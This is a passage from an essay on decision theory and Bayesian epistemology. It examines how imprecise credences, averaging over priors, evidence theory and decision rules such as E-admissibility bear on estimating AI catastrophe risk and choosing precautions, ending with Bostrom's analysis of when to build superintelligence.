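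Permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can allow different credences, can reply that the forecaster didn't choose at random. People have standards of reasoning, such as how much weight to give a prior against a short record, and the evidence may support 0.5% on this forecaster's standards and 10% on someone else's. A pill, by contrast, could leave the forecaster with a credence that doesn't fit their own standards. *Impermissive Bayesianism* examines four of White's arguments against permissivism and finds that all four fail.

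Strict subjectivists, also called subjective Bayesians, take permissivism furthest. They hold that neither forecaster has made a mistake or given the other a reason to revise their probability.

Uniqueness doesn't help much more in practice. It implies that at least one of the two forecasters is wrong, but they can't find out which without a rule that picks out the right credence. White has defended the principle of indifference, but it gives different answers for different partitions. Until someone finds a better rule, people who accept uniqueness can disagree as widely as people who reject it.

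### A set of credences

James Joyce, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley think instead that evidence is sometimes too thin or ambiguous to support any exact number, and that a rational person should then hold a set of credences.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, opposes this view but gives a good example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. We have no statistics on such bags, and no obvious symmetry, to tell us how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. It would be strange to insist on 54%, and more natural to have a range such as 10% to 80%.

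The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee. Each member has precise credences and updates them by Bayes' rule, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. The set therefore contains more information than a range of probabilities. For example, the members may disagree about the probability of extinction by 2100 but all agree that extinction by 2200 is more likely.

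Sets can also represent how much evidence someone has. Suppose one coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and another, which may be heavily biased, has never been tossed. Someone with a single credence would probably give heads 50% for both coins, while someone with a set could give 50% for the first and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second.

Defenders of single credences reply that the difference shows up when we learn more. By the rule of succession, a head on the next toss raises the credence in heads to only 50.5% for the tested coin, but to 67% for the untested one. This is a good reply, although it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin.

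### Walley's interval

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies the set view to the λ formula. It keeps λ fixed and lets γ, the probability of the outcome before any cases, take every value strictly between 0 and 1. After s occurrences in n cases, the credences range from

s / (n + λ) to (s + λ) / (n + λ).

If none of n dangerous technologies has caused a catastrophe, the range for the next one is 0 to λ/(n + λ):

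| λ | Before any cases | After 10 without a catastrophe | After 100 without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 9.1% | 0 to 0.99% |
| 2 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 16.7% | 0 to 2.0% |
| 10 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 50% | 0 to 9.1% |

The model initially places no constraint on the probability of catastrophe, but it still updates on the record. It also avoids one problem with the principle of indifference, because dividing catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control doesn't change the range of probabilities for catastrophe as a whole.

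However, the width of the range, λ/(n + λ), depends on λ, which someone still has to choose. Walley recommended 1 or 2, and even these put the upper limit after ten technologies at 9.1% and 16.7%, respectively. The lower limit stays at zero until a catastrophe happens, so the model can't show that the risk is worth worrying about. Like Carnap's methods, it treats AI as exchangeable with earlier technologies.

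### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, because there is no good account of how to act on a set. He imagines someone who cares only about money and is told in advance that they will be offered two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

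Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so it would be irrational to refuse both. People with a single credence p never refuse both, because at least one bet always has a positive expected value for them. Bet A's expected value is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%, and Bet B's is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%.

But suppose a person's credences in H run from 10% to 80%. Some of them favour bet A and others don't, so it seems rational to refuse it. It then seems rational to refuse bet B too, but by refusing both, the person gives up a guaranteed $5.

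We could avoid this by requiring people to bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to them. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of 45%, it is also too vague to support a price of $45.

Another option is to require anyone who refuses bet A to accept bet B. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who also cares only about money. When she considers bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she refused bet A, so he concludes that rationality can't require her to accept bet B in one case and leave her free to refuse it in the other.

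The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga later acknowledged a gap in his argument. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others had pointed out that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and defend rules that allow refusing both.

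Someone who knows that both bets are coming can compare whole plans. Accepting both beats refusing both by $5 on every credence in the set, so the set view can rule out a plan to refuse both. It is harder to explain why Sally should stick to a better plan once she has refused bet A. This is a real problem for the view's account of how to act on vague evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence any less vague. The problem also gives governments a reason to consider AI policies together, because a government that judges them one at a time could reject two that would be certain to help in combination.

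### Evidence that widens the range

In 2010 White raised a different problem. Let q be a claim you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether q is true takes a fair coin and writes "q" on one side and "not q" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings, so you can see only the writing, and tosses the coin. It lands with "q" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

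Before the toss, every credence in your set gave heads 50%. If the coin shows "q", it has landed heads exactly when q is true. Since the toss was fair, the chance of seeing "q" was 1/2, so

P(heads, given "q" is showing) = P(heads and q) / (1/2) = P(q).

If your credences in q run from 0 to 100%, so do your new credences in heads. Seeing "not q" would have had the same effect. Philosophers call this dilation. It seems absurd that you should lose your precise credence in heads whichever side lands up, when you know nothing about q.

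Something similar can happen with AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Ana's credence in AI catastrophe rose from 10% to 25%, while Ben's fell from 10% to 5.3%. Someone unsure which of them to follow could hold a set containing both credences, which would start at exactly 10% and widen to a range of 5.3% to 25%. Without the break-in, Ana's credence would have fallen to 5.3% and Ben's would have risen to 16.3%, so the range would have widened in that case too.

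This makes dilation less mysterious. Ana and Ben reasoned correctly and the news moved their credences further apart, so it is no surprise that it widens the range of credences of a person who takes both views seriously. In White's case, too, the writing on the coin is evidence about heads for anyone whose credence in q isn't exactly 50%. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that gathering evidence can make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't a special problem for sets of probabilities.

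Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that White's case is still a serious problem for Joyce's version of the view. According to the Reflection Principle, if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. You know that your credences in heads will run from 0 to 100% after the toss, but you now give heads exactly 50%. One reply is that your belief includes more than this range. The committee members most confident of q become the most confident of heads after seeing "q" and the least confident of heads after seeing "not q". These are different states, and you don't know before the toss which one you will be in.

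That is a good answer about belief, but a practical problem remains. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 12%, and the person torn between Ana and Ben always acts on the highest credence in their set. Before July they would reject the precaution, because both credences are 10%. After July they would adopt it whether or not the break-in happened, because the highest credence would be 25% or 16.3%. They could foresee this in June and would still reject the precaution then.

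### Sets that never learn

A set of priors also has to leave some credences out. Suppose someone who wants to assume nothing includes every credence from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for each credence by the likelihood ratio. If the odds take every value from zero to infinity before the evidence, they still do after being multiplied by ten or by a million. Evidence therefore shifts the credences between 0 and 1 but never narrows the range, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

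The same is true of a set containing every method on Carnap's continuum. Walley's model learns only because it fixes λ.

Walley was unmoved by the objection because he thought that the set of all credences is a fair model of complete ignorance, and that we shouldn't expect complete ignorance to be useful. Sets that are almost as wide can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that the set of all credences is never a legitimate state of belief.

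These replies weaken the original case for sets. A set was meant to include every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude, and before any evidence that seems to be all of them. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a general problem for sets with this motivation. To learn, we have to remove some priors for reasons other than evidence, so we again have to argue about which priors are reasonable.

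A more promising idea is to drop any prior that gave a very low probability to what actually happened. This would rule out the prior of someone who was nearly certain that each of the last ten technologies would cause a catastrophe. But it would keep the priors of people who fear only AI, because those fit the record as well as anyone's.

### Averaging over priors

Anyone who wants one number can average. Imagine that Harriet is torn between three views of AI. She gives 5% credence to a view on which human extinction is almost certain, 70% to one on which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one on which the chance is negligible. Her overall credence in extinction is

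0.05 × 100% + 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 0% = 5.7%.

Nearly all of the 5.7% comes from the 5% weight she gives the first view. If she gave it 1% and moved the other four percentage points to the second, the result would be 1.7%. If she weighted the three views equally, it would be 34%. The weights are themselves priors, so she still has to choose among admissible priors when she averages.

The result also depends on when we average. In Walley's model with λ = 2, if we weight every value of γ equally after observing ten harmless technologies, the result is 8.3%. If we weight them equally at the start and update the weights using the record, it is about 3.1%, because high values of γ made that record unlikely.

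An example from an online discussion shows what averaging can do to ignorance. A journalist asks a humble cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he says the probability is above 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and gives a 1% chance to each order of magnitude from there up to 1. His median estimate is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The journalist takes the average,

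1 / (100 × ln 10) ≈ 0.43%,

and reports that a cosmologist gives shutdown a chance of 1 in 230.

The journalist's arithmetic is correct. About nine-tenths of the average comes from the 1% chance that the risk lies between 10% and 100%. The cosmologist probably didn't believe that 1% figure. He got it only by dividing his range into a hundred equal parts. If he had started from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and divided the range in the same way, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300.

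The choice matters if he has to act on the number. Suppose a device would rule out a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. He should use it if the average is 1 in 230 but not if it is 1 in 2,300. He would tell people more by reporting that he gives a 1% chance to our living in a high-risk world, because they could then ask him why.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that averages are misleading for AI too. It is based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who estimated the probability of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, at any time, if anyone built AGI. The average answer was 23.2%. Multiplying the average answers for the separate steps of an argument adapted from Carlsmith's gave 18.7%. But the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

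If a catastrophe requires several steps, one unlikely step is enough to make its overall probability small. Suppose it requires two independent steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, regardless of the chance of the other. In three of the four possible combinations the risk is below 1%, and in the fourth it is 98%. The average risk is 25%, even though there is a 75% chance that the risk is below 1%.

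Someone who has to decide without learning more should use the 25%, but anyone who can investigate first has a good reason to find out which combination is real. The essay sensibly recommends more research of this kind, but its 1.6% shouldn't replace the average as the probability of catastrophe.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes using evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, to ask experts for more than a probability. "Belief" in catastrophe measures the strength of the evidence for it, and "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

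We can calculate Belief and Plausibility from three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die with one star, two blank sides and three unseen sides, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6.

If an expert gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.25, we can't tell what the three numbers are. They could be [0.25, 0.75, 0], from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring. They could also be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from an expert who knows almost nothing. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

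These questions could show the source of people's disagreement. Lohn considers two groups whose estimates of existential catastrophe are 0.25 and 0.001. Both could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the first group's numbers are [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the second's are [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Their dispute would be about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Nobody has asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility.

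To convert the three numbers into a probability, Lohn uses

p = C / (C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. Lohn notes that this amounts to a uniform prior of 0.5. In terms of Bayes' rule, we start with even odds and multiply by C/N. For the ignorant expert, C/N is 1/3, so even odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Starting from a prior of 10% instead would give 3.6%. Lohn's conversion therefore relies on the principle of indifference, applied to catastrophe and no catastrophe.

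Combining experts requires more assumptions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If everything else is ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32,

with a Plausibility of 1. If everything else is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the experts partly contradict each other, and the result depends on how we handle the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the other numbers, which gives a Belief and Plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

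Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a third method, similar to a geometric average. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify something unknowable. The two extra questions are still worth asking, because an expert who knows almost nothing should not look the same as one who has found good reasons for reassurance.

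### Choosing a precaution

People don't always need to agree on a credence to agree on what to do. Take the range from 0.25% to 12%, which covers the middle half of the 2022 tournament's AI experts on extinction by 2100, and suppose that extinction would cost 1,000 units of whatever we value. A research programme costs 0.1 units and would prevent a tenth of the possible extinctions. A strict limit on AI development costs 5 units and would prevent half. If p is the probability of extinction without either measure, the expected gains are

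research programme: 100p − 0.1

strict limit: 500p − 5.

The programme breaks even at 0.1%, below the whole range. The limit breaks even at 1%, inside it. If we consider each measure on its own, common decision rules give these answers:

| Rule | Research programme | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a credence of 0.5% | Adopt (gain of 0.4) | Reject (loss of 2.5) |
| Expected value with a credence of 3% | Adopt (gain of 2.9) | Adopt (gain of 10) |
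| Worst case over the range | Adopt | Adopt |
| E-admissibility | Adopt | Either is permissible |

The expected-value rule needs a single credence, so the decision about the strict limit depends on which prior is used, although the decision about the research programme does not.

The worst-case rule compares options by their lowest expected value across the set, which here comes from the 12% credence. At that credence, the expected loss is 120 units without the limit and 65 with it, including the loss the limit itself causes, so the rule favours the limit.

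Many people are cautious in a similar way. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single set of probabilities explains both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule explains both, because red has a 1/3 chance while blue might have none, and "not red" has a 2/3 chance while "not blue" might have only 1/3.

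For AI, this caution gives a great deal of influence to whoever holds the highest credence in the set. If we add Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the rule would favour a limit that caused almost half as much loss as extinction. If the set instead includes the view that the limit would give the lead to a careless country and raise the risk from 12% to 15%, the worst expected loss with the limit is 155 units, and the rule rejects it.

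Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value on at least one credence in the set. The research programme is better on every credence in the set, so the rule requires it. The rule permits either adopting or rejecting the strict limit, and Levi let people choose between permissible options using further conditions that depend on their values. The rule therefore reflects the disagreement accurately but doesn't settle whether a government should adopt the limit.

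Benétreau-Dupin lists a still more permissive rule, interval dominance, which requires an option only if its lowest expected value exceeds the other option's highest. The expected loss runs from 2.35 to 108.1 units with the research programme and from 2.5 to 120 without it. The rule compares only the ends of these ranges, which overlap, so it doesn't require the programme even though every credence in the set favours it.

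The break-even probability also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If extinction is counted as a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, the strict limit breaks even at 0.001%, far below the experts' range, so their disagreement no longer affects the decision.

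One worry is that a large enough disaster could then justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answer works for a set of priors whose lowest probability is 0.25%, but Walley's range after ten harmless technologies starts at zero. The same principle also applies to a limit on AI if the limit could itself lead to a war that ends humanity.

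Price adds that the probabilities used to manage risks are often imprecise and contested, and that we have to use them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor would still want a better justification before a state restricts what people may build. The research programme is easier to defend to them than the strict limit because it restricts nobody.

### When to build superintelligence

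Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what to do across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe rather than settling on one. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today.

Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

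(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. Nearly every published estimate is on the same side of that threshold, so on these assumptions the dispute about priors hardly matters.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, it would fall to 33%. Maximizing life expectancy can also favor a terrible gamble. At a 96% risk of catastrophe, launching raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56, even though everyone would almost certainly die at once. Some of Bostrom's later models give less weight to additional years of life or to years in the distant future.

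In the more realistic models, people can wait to launch while safety research reduces the risk, but others keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom finds that when the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. Higher risks justify longer delays, but typically of less than ten years. An early launch is also favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

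A rough calculation shows how the initial risk comes back into the decision. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. If a year of research reduces the launch risk by a tenth, someone who starts at 10% has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch, but only

0.975 × 0.91 ≈ 88.7%

if everyone waits a year. Someone who starts at 50% improves their chance from 50% to 53.6% by waiting. The break-even point is about 20%, so people whose estimates of the launch risk lie between 0.25% and 12% could all agree not to wait. But if a year of research halves the risk, the break-even point falls to about 5%, and those people would disagree again.

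All of this leaves out future generations. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if we count everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Two people with the same credence in catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether to wait a year or a century.
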